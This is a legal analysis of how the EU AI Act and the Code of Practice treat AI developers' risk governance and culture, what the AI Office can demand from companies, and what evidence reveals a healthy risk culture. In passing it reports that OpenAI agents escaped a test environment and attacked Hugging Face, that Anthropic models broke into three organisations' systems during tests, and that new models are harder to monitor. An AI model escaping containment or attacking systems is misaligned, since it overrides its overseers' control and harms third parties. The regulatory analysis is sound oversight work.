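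The recital also doesn't mention culture. "Accountability and governance processes" describes Measure 8.1 well and Measure 8.2, on resources, reasonably well, but it covers only part of Measure 8.3. An internal reporting channel, a staff survey, a rule on bonuses and the yearly notice about whistleblower protection are all governance processes, but the tone that leaders set is not a process in any ordinary sense. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it described a culture problem as the failure of a process, for instance by showing that reports from staff went unanswered for months.

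Suppose that a signatory's engineer warns that a test for dangerous biological capabilities was too easy to reveal much. Her manager removes her from the project, nobody repeats the test, and the company releases the model with a Model Report that describes the risk as low. The Commission could argue in three steps:

1. The company broke Measure 8.3, because it discouraged challenge and did not act on a report.
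2. As a result, it did not properly assess a specific systemic risk before the release.
3. It therefore infringed Article 55(1), which requires it to assess such risks.

If the Commission can prove the second step, it hardly needs the first, because an inadequate assessment infringes Article 55(1) whatever the reason. Evidence about culture would mainly explain how the failure happened and why it might happen again.

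The case is much harder to make if the second step is missing. Suppose the company had removed the engineer but another team had repeated the test properly. The Commission would then have to argue that a company that punishes people for raising concerns is failing in its duty to assess risks, even though this assessment turned out well. That is a sensible view of risk management, since the next engineer will probably keep quiet, but it is a strained reading of Article 55(1) and relies heavily on a recital that does not mention culture.

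The Commission may have a shorter route through Article 55(2). The duty to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance falls on providers who "do not adhere" to an approved code, and a company can sign a code without adhering to it. On this reading, a signatory that ignores Measure 8.3 has to show the Commission how else it addresses the same problem. If it can't, it has arguably infringed Article 55(2), which is itself a provision of the Regulation. The Commission would not need to prove that a particular risk assessment was inadequate.

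This argument would make the Code more useful to the Commission without treating it as law. But it is unclear how much a signatory has to get wrong before it no longer "adheres" to the Code. A company that follows nine Commitments and most of the tenth would say that it adheres with a minor lapse. It would add that Article 55(2) is about ways to comply with Article 55(1), so a company has nothing to demonstrate if Article 55(1) does not require a healthy culture. No court has ruled on either route.

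### How the Commission monitors signatories

Article 56(6) requires the Commission and the Board to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether participants achieve the objectives of a code. This monitoring concerns the objectives rather than individual Measures, and Article 56 provides no penalty for a participant that falls short.

Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether model providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. The Commission could argue from the word "including" that adherence is part of compliance. The more natural reading is that Article 89 determines what the AI Office may monitor, not what the Commission may punish. Article 101 supports this reading because it mentions codes of practice only as a factor in setting the amount of a fine.

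In practice, the Code has more influence than its legal status alone would give it. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring their adherence to the Code, and that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open. An official supervising a signatory would therefore start by asking whether the company does what it promised in the Code. Those promises include Measure 8.3, so the official can ask about staff surveys and reporting channels without first explaining how they relate to Article 55.

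The Commission published guidelines for model providers in July 2025 that explain its approach in more detail. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that they are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company would be unwise to ignore them.

In the guidelines, the AI Office promised that for a year from 2 August 2025 it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, not as having broken the Code. That year is over, and the Commission now says it will enforce "full compliance with all obligations" of model providers, including through fines. "Obligations" most naturally means the duties in the Act, so the end of the good-faith year did not turn the Code's commitments into law. But a company that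 has still not set up a reporting channel can no longer excuse the delay by saying that it only recently signed.

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make the application of the Code more coherent, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Taskforce could also make the promise about culture more precise, for example by agreeing on how often a company should survey its staff. Its members have an obvious interest in undemanding standards, but a shared standard would at least make it harder for one company to do nothing.

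The AI Office will also review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. It could use the review to rewrite Measure 8.3. But signatories would have to sign the updated text, so a company that disliked a stricter promise about culture could presumably decline to sign.

### Full signatories, xAI and Meta

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. The trade publication TechInformed had counted more than 25 signatories soon after the Code came out, so the list has become shorter, though it is unclear why.

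The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies Commitment 8 applies to. Most of the 21 are fairly small, and the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8, matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Other providers can choose to apply the chapter to their models but must specify which ones.

A full signatory with such a model, such as OpenAI or Google, has to show that it keeps all three promises in Commitment 8. Its Framework is the natural starting point for responsibilities, but the company needs other evidence for resources and culture, because the Code does not clearly require the Framework to cover them. If the company departs from one of the promises, it would be sensible to tell the AI Office early and explain what it does instead. That would fit the Commission's preference for dialogue and prepare the company for the argument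 that Article 55(2) requires an alternative.

xAI's partial signature might suggest that it has promised less about governance than OpenAI has. For systemic risk this is wrong, since Commitment 8 is in the one chapter that xAI signed. It owes the same promises on responsibilities, resources and risk culture as a full signatory. xAI complained of "overreach" when it declined to sign the other chapters, but that complaint would not help it resist questions about Measure 8.3.

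xAI avoided the promises on transparency and copyright, including the one to assign responsibility for its copyright policy. It still has to comply with the Act in those areas, and the European Commission expects it to demonstrate this through alternative adequate means. A company that signed only the transparency and copyright chapters would have made no promise about risk culture, and would be in the same position as Meta on systemic risk.

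Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive, so it has no commitment under Measure 8.3 to break. But if Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55(1) applies to it just as it does to Google, and Meta has to show the Commission an adequate alternative way of complying.

The European Commission expects companies in this position to report the measures they have taken and explain why these are enough. It suggests, for example, a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. For Commitment 8, Meta might show that it has an equivalent arrangement, such as a board committee that oversees risk and a channel for staff concerns, or describe a different system and argue that it works just as well. It could also say that Article 55 does not require anything on risk culture and leave that part of the comparison blank.

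Leaving it blank would be legally defensible but unattractive. The Commission cannot fault Meta merely for failing to do what Measure 8.3 describes, because that would make the Code compulsory in practice. But it has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office knows less about how they comply. The AI Office could easily ask about an unexplained gap on governance. Christoph argues that if the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently, more companies will have a reason to sign.

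Signing the Code affects how a company demonstrates compliance and where the AI Office starts asking questions, but Article 55(1) imposes the same duty on OpenAI, xAI and Meta. If the Commission finds that a signatory infringed Article 55(1) by neglecting its risk culture, it has to accept that a non-signatory can infringe it in the same way. A signatory's lawyers would certainly ask whether every provider of a model with systemic risk has a legal duty to maintain a healthy risk culture, including those that refused to promise one, and the Commission would need to be willing to answer yes.

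## What can the AI Office demand to know about how a company is run?

Before the Commission can argue that a poor risk culture infringes Article 55 of the AI Act, it has to find out how the company makes decisions. Signatories have promised to file some of this information without being asked. For the rest, the AI Office can ask informally, send a formal request under Article 91, or evaluate the model under Article 92. Evaluation is the most intrusive option but the least useful for studying an organisation, because it gives access only to the model.

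### What signatories file unprompted

The Framework is the AI Office's first source on how a signatory is organised. Under Measure 1.4 of the Code, the signatory gives the Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it, and again after every update. The Framework includes the description of responsibilities under Measure 1.1, so if a company moves risk monitoring from its Chief Risk Officer to its Head of Research, the updated version should show this, and the AI Office can ask why.

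The Model Report shows how the organisation worked in one case. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory has to explain why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input. The Measure does not mention objections from staff, so a company can truthfully write that its release committee approved the model and leave out that two of the five members voted against. Still, if the Framework gives release decisions to a committee and the Model Report describes a decision by the chief executive alone, officials have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

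The serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires have left gaps so far. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, told journalists in November 2026 that the AI Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are doing.

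Measure 10.1 also commits signatories to keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. They do not file these records, but keep them so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the chapter. A company with no record of why it overruled its risk team would struggle to show this, even if the decision was right.

### Technical compliance dialogues

Until August 2026, technical compliance dialogues were the AI Office's main way of getting information beyond what companies had filed. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the tone was "very cooperative".

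Conversations are better than formal letters for learning about a company's culture, because officials can follow up immediately when an answer is vague. For example, they can ask a Chief Risk Officer when she last delayed a release and what happened next. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before the AI Office requests access to a model, and under Article 92 the topics can include the provider's internal procedures for mitigating systemic risk.

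However, the company decides how much to say in a dialogue. The Act's fines for incorrect or incomplete information apply to answers to formal requests, so an evasive answer in a dialogue has no direct legal consequence. But it may lead the AI Office to ask again in a formal request.

This seems to have happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to CNA's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and an official said the Commission might follow up "more formally". The AI Office sent formal requests within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which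 relays a Euronews report, it did so because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

### What a formal request can cover

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies. The article does not list board minutes, staff surveys or pay records, so the Commission can request them only if it needs them to assess compliance with the Act.

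The Commission has to show less to request information than to prove an infringement. It only has to explain why the information would help it judge whether the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks properly. It can ask about risk culture without first establishing that Article 55 requires a healthy one. Recital 114's mention of governance processes should usually be enough to justify questions about who makes decisions and how.

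The case for each type of record is different:

- **Board minutes** have the closest link to Article 55 if they concern the release of a particular model, because they may record how the company weighed the risks. This does not justify a request for a full year of minutes, most of which will deal with finance, hiring and other matters.
- **Staff surveys** are clearly relevant if the company cites them as evidence of a healthy culture. If it has never run one, a request can establish that fact, but Article 91 does not allow the Commission to make the company run a survey.
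- **Pay criteria** are the hardest to justify, since a bonus scheme is only indirectly connected to any single risk assessment. The Commission could reasonably ask for the criteria that apply to executives who own or monitor systemic risk, because a bonus for launching on time might bias their judgement. A list of individual salaries would go too far.

According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a Commission request to a cement producer because its stated reasons were too vague. A request for "all documents relating to risk culture" would invite a similar challenge under the AI Act.

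Competition law also suggests a limit on what the AI Office can ask. Under *Orkem* (1989), the Commission can demand facts and existing documents, but it cannot force a company to admit an infringement. By this standard, the AI Office could ask a company to list the concerns that staff raised about a model, but not to explain why it ignored them.

Companies may also refuse to hand over records from before a model's release, citing the Act's exclusion for testing and development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market.

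The objection is weak for a model that the company has since released, because the Commission could hardly check the company's risk assessment without records from when the company carried it out.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is almost certainly wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

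There were two sets of questions. The safety and security set went to some developers of the most advanced models. As Virkkunen described it to Euractiv, it covered:

- cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure, especially measures to stop humans or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access the company gives to external evaluators;
- how it takes safety recommendations from outsiders into account;
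- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen said that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

The copyright set covered how companies comply with EU copyright rules. It went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

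Accounts differ on which set of questions went to "more than 30" companies. Euractiv and Mondaq give this number for the copyright set alone. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier used it for all recipients "in two main areas", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Most likely, slightly more than 30 companies received a request in total, most of them received the copyright questions, and a smaller group received questions on safety. This fits Mätzler's account that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" under Article 55. The Commission has not published a breakdown, so the size of the safety group is unknown.

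The Commission did not name the recipients either. They were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). At first, Regnier would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. By October, press reports such as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named both companies and linked the requests to the hacking incidents. These were probably the August requests rather than a second round, because the topics Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August requests on safety.

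Article 91 requires each request to set a deadline for replies. None of the public accounts gives that deadline, but it was probably fairly short. On 11 October, just under seven weeks after the requests went out, the Commission was already reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 9 November, Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was still analysing their replies.

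By then the AI Office had already sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office also asked how the two companies had changed their "risk assessment, security and safety practices" in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these questions were a second formal request under Article 91 or a less formal follow-up.

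None of the known questions in either round was about the division of responsibilities, the resources of risk teams, or risk culture, though two came close. The August question about recommendations from outsiders concerns how a company responds to criticism, which is part of culture, but it doesn't cover criticism from staff. A company could answer the November question about changed practices by reporting that it had strengthened its risk team or changed who approves a test, but a purely technical answer would be just as acceptable. The full text of the requests is not public, so they may include governance questions that nobody has reported.

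The omission is a little surprising because, according to cash.ch, Commissioner Virkkunen said in October that some AI companies are under pressure and may release products without testing them sufficiently. That is a concern about incentives, and the AI Office could have asked who in each company can resist the pressure. It may have started with the questions that are easiest to check. An official can compare a company's account of its external evaluations with the evaluators' own reports, but a company's first answer about culture would probably consist of policies and assurances.

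### Does a company have to answer a "simple request"?

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a specific meaning elsewhere in the same Act. Under the new Article 75a, which covers AI systems supervised by the AI Office, the Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A simple request must tell the company that it need not reply, although any reply must be correct and not misleading. According to Agence Europe, the Member States added the exemption from replying while negotiating the Omnibus.

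Article 91 contains no such distinction. It provides for one kind of request to model providers, and the Act allows fines for failing to comply with it. Mondaq and Euractiv both describe replies as legally required. Companies therefore probably had a duty to answer the August requests, because the AI Office cannot make a statutory duty voluntary by changing a request's title.

The title "simple request" could still help a company that did not reply. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a company that read the term in its Article 75a sense would argue that its mistake was understandable. The Commission seems unlikely to fine anyone for ignoring a first letter anyway. According to Euractiv, it can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. The companies apparently all replied, so this has not been tested.

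In a future request on risk culture, the AI Office would do better to drop the word "simple" and state plainly that Article 91 requires an answer, because companies have more reason to withhold a critical staff survey than a description of their cybersecurity.

### Article 92 gives access to the model, not the company

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to assess compliance when the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. Because this is a power to test the model, it is poorly suited to investigating a company's culture, even when the company's answers about its culture are unsatisfactory.

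*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when evaluating a model, to demand access through a programming interface, access to the source code and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), or access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. It can also appoint independent experts, after checking whether they share owners or staff with the provider or have had recent contracts with it.

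Under the regulation, access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This phrase refers to access to the model, because it appears in an article on access to general-purpose AI models, and the same article limits that access to what is appropriate for the evaluation. Evaluators may, for example, use a version of the model without the safety filters that customers face, if the company's own engineers can. The phrase does not let officials read internal messages or personnel files just because employees can, and an expert in organisational behaviour could not rely on it to interview the engineers.

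An evaluation can still raise questions about culture indirectly. If the AI Office finds a dangerous capability that the Model Report ruled out, it will want to know whether anyone at the company had noticed it and what happened to any warning they gave. It would have to request that information under Article 91. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. The Commission may therefore soon be able to check Model Reports against its own test results more often.

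### No inspections and no interviews

The Commission cannot enter a model provider's premises or question its staff under Chapter V. The Omnibus reserved those powers for AI systems, and the implementing regulation could not extend them, because it only governs how the Commission uses the powers in the Act.

The Commission does have these powers over very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Article 67 of the DSA covers requests for information, Article 68 interviews, and Article 69 inspections. The table compares these powers with those in the AI Act.

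| Power | Model providers (AI Act, Articles 91 and 92) | AI systems under the AI Office (AI Act, Article 75a) | Very large platforms and search engines (DSA, Articles 67 to 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no fine for silence | No | Yes, simple request | Yes, simple request |
| Request with a duty to answer | Yes | Yes, by decision | Yes, by decision |
| Interviews with people who consent | No express power | No express power | Yes |
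| Inspection of premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Questions to staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the technology | Yes, the model | Yes, the system | Yes, including algorithms |

Two other DSA powers would be particularly useful for studying culture. During an inspection, the Commission can require explanations of a company's "organisation", as well as its algorithms and business practices. It can also request information from other businesses that may have it, such as the company's auditors. Article 91 of the AI Act applies only to the provider, so the AI Office cannot use it to make an outside evaluator describe how the company reacted to bad results.

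Requests about a company's organisation are not unusual for the Commission. In an investigation under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, it asked the online marketplace Temu for documents on the "organisation and management" of its EU activities, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). It also inspected Temu's premises in Ireland without warning in December 2025. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several of its requests. Officials can use an inspection to look for documents that a company did not send, but they cannot do this with a model provider.

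Some model providers, such as Meta and Google, also run very large platforms, so the Commission could inspect them under Article 69 of the DSA. But a recital that the European Parliament and Council added through the Omnibus states that authorities may use information gathered under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

The new powers over AI systems offer a more promising but still uncertain route. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models underneath it, so the AI Office could inspect OpenAI's premises in the EU if it suspected that ChatGPT broke the transparency rules. Article 75a restricts the use of the information gathered to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes Chapter V. If officials found a memo ordering staff to stop documenting safety concerns, the Commission could argue that this wording lets it use the memo in an Article 55 case.

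OpenAI would reply that the Act allows these inspections only for supervising AI systems, and that the AI Office must tell a company the subject and purpose of each inspection. That reply would be convincing if the AI Office had used the inspection as a pretext for investigating the company's culture, and less so if officials found the memo by chance. No court has considered the point. Inspections would also be of limited use for companies that make their main decisions in California, since officials can enter only premises in the EU.

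Without interviews, the AI Office depends on staff who come forward. It has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, according to Mätzler. These may be its best sources on culture. A whistleblower can tell the Office which meeting to ask about, making it much easier to write a precise request under Article 91.

Three civil society organisations and their supporters have also criticised the lack of verification, Uuk reports. In an open letter to EU leaders, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. Claims about culture are even harder to check, because the AI Office cannot run a test of its own.

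### A request about Measure 8.3

The AI Office could still ask about risk culture under the powers it has. Suppose that a signatory released a model with systemic risk in October 2026, called Model X here. A short request might read as follows:

> **Legal basis:** Article 91(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.
>
> **Purpose:** To assess whether the provider has complied with its duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks from Model X. Because the provider relies on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, this request concerns how it implemented Measure 8.3 for this model.
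>
> **Information required, for the six months before release:**
>
> 1. A description of the measures the provider took to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk, with the documents adopting them.
> 2. The questions, response rates and aggregate results of any anonymous staff survey on raising concerns about systemic risk. If there was none, please say so.
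> 3. A list of concerns about systemic risks from Model X that staff raised through internal channels, with the date, subject and provider's response for each. Please omit staff names.
> 4. The parts of minutes and briefing papers that record the decision to release Model X, including any objections and replies.
> 5. The written bonus criteria for executives who own or monitor systemic risk, so far as they concern release dates, revenue or risk management.
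>
> **Deadline:** 20 working days from receipt.
>
> **Fines:** Under Article 101, the Commission may fine the provider for failing to reply or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The purpose cites Article 55 before the Code because Article 91 concerns compliance with the Act. If the request cited only Measure 8.3, the company could reply that the Code is voluntary. Limiting the request to one model and six months makes it easier to defend as proportionate. All the questions are for facts and documents rather than admissions.

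The first item lets the company present its own evidence, since the indicators in Measure 8.3 are only examples. For the same reason, a company can answer the second item even if it did not run a survey. The third item leaves out names because staff might stop using an internal channel if they learned that their names went to a regulator with their reports.

A company's lawyers would probably object most to the fourth and fifth items. They might black out legal advice in the board papers, since EU law protects advice from independent lawyers, and argue that bonuses have nothing to do with Model X. The AI Office could drop the fifth item without losing much. The fourth is more valuable because it covers the only records on the list that staff wrote before the decision was made.

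The same request would need a different purpose for a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, because the AI Office could not ask how it implemented Measure 8.3. The AI Office could instead ask how Meta makes sure that concerns about systemic risk reach the people who decide on a release, and request the same minutes and list of concerns. If Meta replied that it has no such process, the AI Office would at least have a written record of that.

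## What evidence would show a healthy or unhealthy risk culture?

The AI Office has to infer a company's risk culture from what the company publishes, how staff answer surveys, what happens to the concerns staff raise, and what comes to light when something goes wrong. A record generally deserves more weight if its author did not expect a regulator to read it. For example, an engineer's message about a failed test is usually better evidence than a paragraph on culture that the legal department has edited.

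### Published frameworks

Many developers publish a version of their safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five of them with the governance Measures in the final Code. The table summarises the findings from November 2025.

| Company and date of framework | Decisions and oversight | Assurance | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee | Audits of the security programme | Anonymous channels to the officer and the board; no retaliation; no non-disparagement clauses that could discourage staff from raising safety issues |
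| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leadership decides after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse decisions | Independent security audits | Staff can read summaries of the group's test results and recommendations; the company tracks and investigates reported concerns |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal councils approve response plans and review implementation (from the previous version) | Auditing appears only as an example of a safeguard | No mention of internal reporting or retaliation |
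| xAI, August 2025 | No oversight body; designated risk owners | No mention | Staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |
| Meta, July 2025 | An unspecified leadership team decides | No mention | No mention of internal reporting or retaliation |

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to meeting Commitment 8, but their frameworks leave gaps. The audits they describe mainly concern security, such as protecting a model from theft, while assurance under Measure 8.1 covers the company's systemic risk processes as a whole. The comparison contains nothing on how much staff, money or computing power any of the five companies gives its risk team. The only headcount is for Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has 20 to 30 technical staff in its safety teams but no published framework.

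xAI's provision on government agencies is narrower than the Code's indicator on retaliation, which covers information about systemic risks whether or not they are imminent. xAI also said it intended to publish an employee survey, but on important future developments in AI. That is not the kind of survey Measure 8.3 describes, which asks whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

The comparison leaves out Microsoft and Mistral AI, which have both signed the full Code. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, refers to board oversight and internal audit. It also says staff can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation.

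These findings are about documents, and some companies have since replaced theirs. A framework that does not mention retaliation is weak evidence that the company tolerates it, because large companies often have rules on speaking up that apply to all staff. The unredacted Frameworks that signatories file with the AI Office may also contain more information than the public versions. An earlier study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is of limited use today because it compares company practice with the third draft of the Code. There seems to be no comparable public study of the frameworks in force in late 2026.

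A framework can also describe a healthy risk culture without giving the AI Office much evidence that the company has one. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and contains a section called "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". METR released it into the public domain, so any company can copy that section word for word, whatever its own culture is like.

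A Framework must describe how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. In its template, METR takes this to mean Commitments 2 to 6, because the Code's glossary defines systemic risk assessment by reference to Commitments 2 to 4, and the mitigations are in Commitments 5 and 6. On this reading, a Framework can omit culture, which Commitment 8 covers. METR's interpretation is not binding, but it makes it harder for the Commission to treat the omission as a breach in itself.

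Frameworks are most useful as a standard for checking conduct. OpenAI says it tracks and investigates every reported concern, so it should have records of those concerns. If the AI Office asked for the records and OpenAI had none, either nobody had reported anything or the company had not followed its own policy.

### Staff surveys

Researchers have surveyed staff in other industries for decades to measure "safety climate", their shared perception of how much their organisation really values safety. They usually treat climate as the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can capture at a given moment.

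Safety climate scores have some connection with accidents. Zohar (2000) surveyed 534 production workers in 53 work groups at a manufacturing company, then counted minor injuries over the next five months. Groups whose members thought their supervisors cared more about safety had fewer injuries. The study also shows that climate can differ a good deal between teams at the same company.

The connection is modest, though. A meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues (2010), which pooled the results of many studies, found correlations of roughly −0.2 to −0.3 between organisational safety climate and injuries, so climate scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in injuries. Past injuries also predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted future injuries. A bad score may therefore reflect an accident that has already happened, and a survey at OpenAI in August 2026 would probably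 have reflected the Hugging Face incident more than the culture that preceded it.

The same meta-analysis found that perceived management commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries. The surveys mentioned in Measure 8.3 do not cover management commitment. A company would learn more from its survey if it also asked whether managers delay a launch when a safety test is unfinished.

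It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI companies. Factories have enough minor injuries for researchers to calculate a correlation, but the incidents that matter under Article 55 are rare and can be very large. An organisation that prevents small accidents well can still be bad at preventing catastrophic ones. There seems to be no research on whether survey scores predict safety failures at AI developers.

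Surveys can still give a useful warning. In late 2004, BP commissioned a safety culture assessment of its refinery in Texas City. In January 2005, the consultants reported that many workers feared a catastrophe and that production and budgets came before safety, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's later accident report. Two months later, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people.

The important evidence about BP's culture was how managers responded to the survey's answers. BP could have cited the survey itself as a sign of a healthy culture, because it had asked staff for their honest opinion and they had given it. So the AI Office should give at least as much weight to what a company did after a bad survey as to the score. A company that had mediocre results and then changed who approves releases has better evidence of a healthy culture than one with excellent results and no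 follow-up.

A company that only wants a good score can get one in several ways:

- It can run the survey just after a successful launch, when staff are in a good mood.
- It can ask whether staff "feel comfortable" raising concerns, which invites a polite yes, rather than whether they kept a concern to themselves in the past six months.
- It can tie managers' bonuses to the results, so that managers encourage their teams to answer positively.
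- It can collect so much information about age, role and location that staff doubt the survey is really anonymous.
- It can publish only the company-wide average.

A problem in one department is probably easy to overlook in a company-wide survey. Suppose that 460 of 500 employees, or 92%, say they feel comfortable raising concerns, but only 8 of the 20 people who test models for dangerous capabilities do. The average is high because most employees do other work, such as sales and design. The AI Office would therefore need results by department, except where a group is so small that the figures would identify individuals. It would also need the response rate, since staff who distrust a survey may ignore it.

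### Internal reporting channels

The number of reports made through an internal channel is weak evidence of a company's risk culture, partly because the company can raise it by encouraging staff to report minor issues, such as broken links in the safety handbook.

How the company responds to each report is more revealing. The AI Office could take ten concerns from the company's log and check whether anyone answered the engineer who raised each one, whether the answer dealt with the substance, and whether the company repeated a test, changed a decision, or explained why it did neither. It could also check whether the engineer was still working on the same project six months later. A transfer may have an innocent explanation, but if four of the ten engineers had moved to unrelated work, the company would need to explain why.

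The Office could also work backwards from a known problem. If a safety test turned out to be flawed, someone at the company may have noticed before the release, and the Office could check the log for a report. The lack of a report would be inconclusive, because whoever noticed the flaw might have raised it in a chat message and had it fixed the same afternoon, which would be a sign of a healthy culture. But if the chat messages show that three people knew about the flaw and agreed that reporting it was pointless, that is strong evidence of an unhealthy culture.

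Both checks depend on the company handing over complete records, because the AI Office cannot search for them itself.

### Whistleblowers

People inside a company can fill some of these gaps. Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower directive, prohibits retaliation against people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work and report them. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. If a whistleblower shows in court that they made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer has to prove it acted for other reasons.

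Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the Directive to infringements of the Act. The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, so for more than eight months its users had no specific protection for AI Act reports. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Under the Directive, people who report to an EU body have the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

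The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended such a channel and wanted whistleblowers to have the same rights as they have with national channels. Their statement, included in the web edition of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions response timelines, options for public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets. Clarity about trade secrets matters because an engineer who does not know whether she may attach a confidential test report will probably leave it out, and an allegation without documents is much harder to use.

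The Directive may also fail to protect reports about culture, because it covers reports of breaches of the law, and it is unsettled whether a poor risk culture breaches the AI Act. A whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. An engineer who reports that managers ignored warnings about a particular model should therefore be protected, since she can reasonably believe that this infringes Article 55. An employee who reports only that the company rewards speed over caution is in a weaker position. The Code's indicator on retaliation is broader than the Directive here, because it covers information about systemic risks even if nobody has broken the law.

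Many of the people who know most about these companies also work outside the EU. The Directive takes effect through the national laws of the Member States, so an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian employment contract would have great difficulty using it to challenge her dismissal. California's own law, SB 53, protects some employees of AI developers who report serious risks to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but it does not mention foreign regulators.

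The Code could help here, but only indirectly, because a signatory's promise is not limited to staff in the EU. If a signatory dismissed a Californian engineer for writing to the AI Office, the Commission could cite the dismissal as evidence of an unhealthy culture, although this would not get the engineer her job back.

A whistleblower's report is stronger when documents or other witnesses support it. A dated email in which a manager tells staff to stop running a test is strong evidence, while a general description of a toxic workplace might reflect a personal grievance. Independent accounts of the same incident from several people are much more convincing than one person's account. Anonymity protects the source but makes an allegation harder to use, because the company may be able to work out who made it once the Commission describes the facts.

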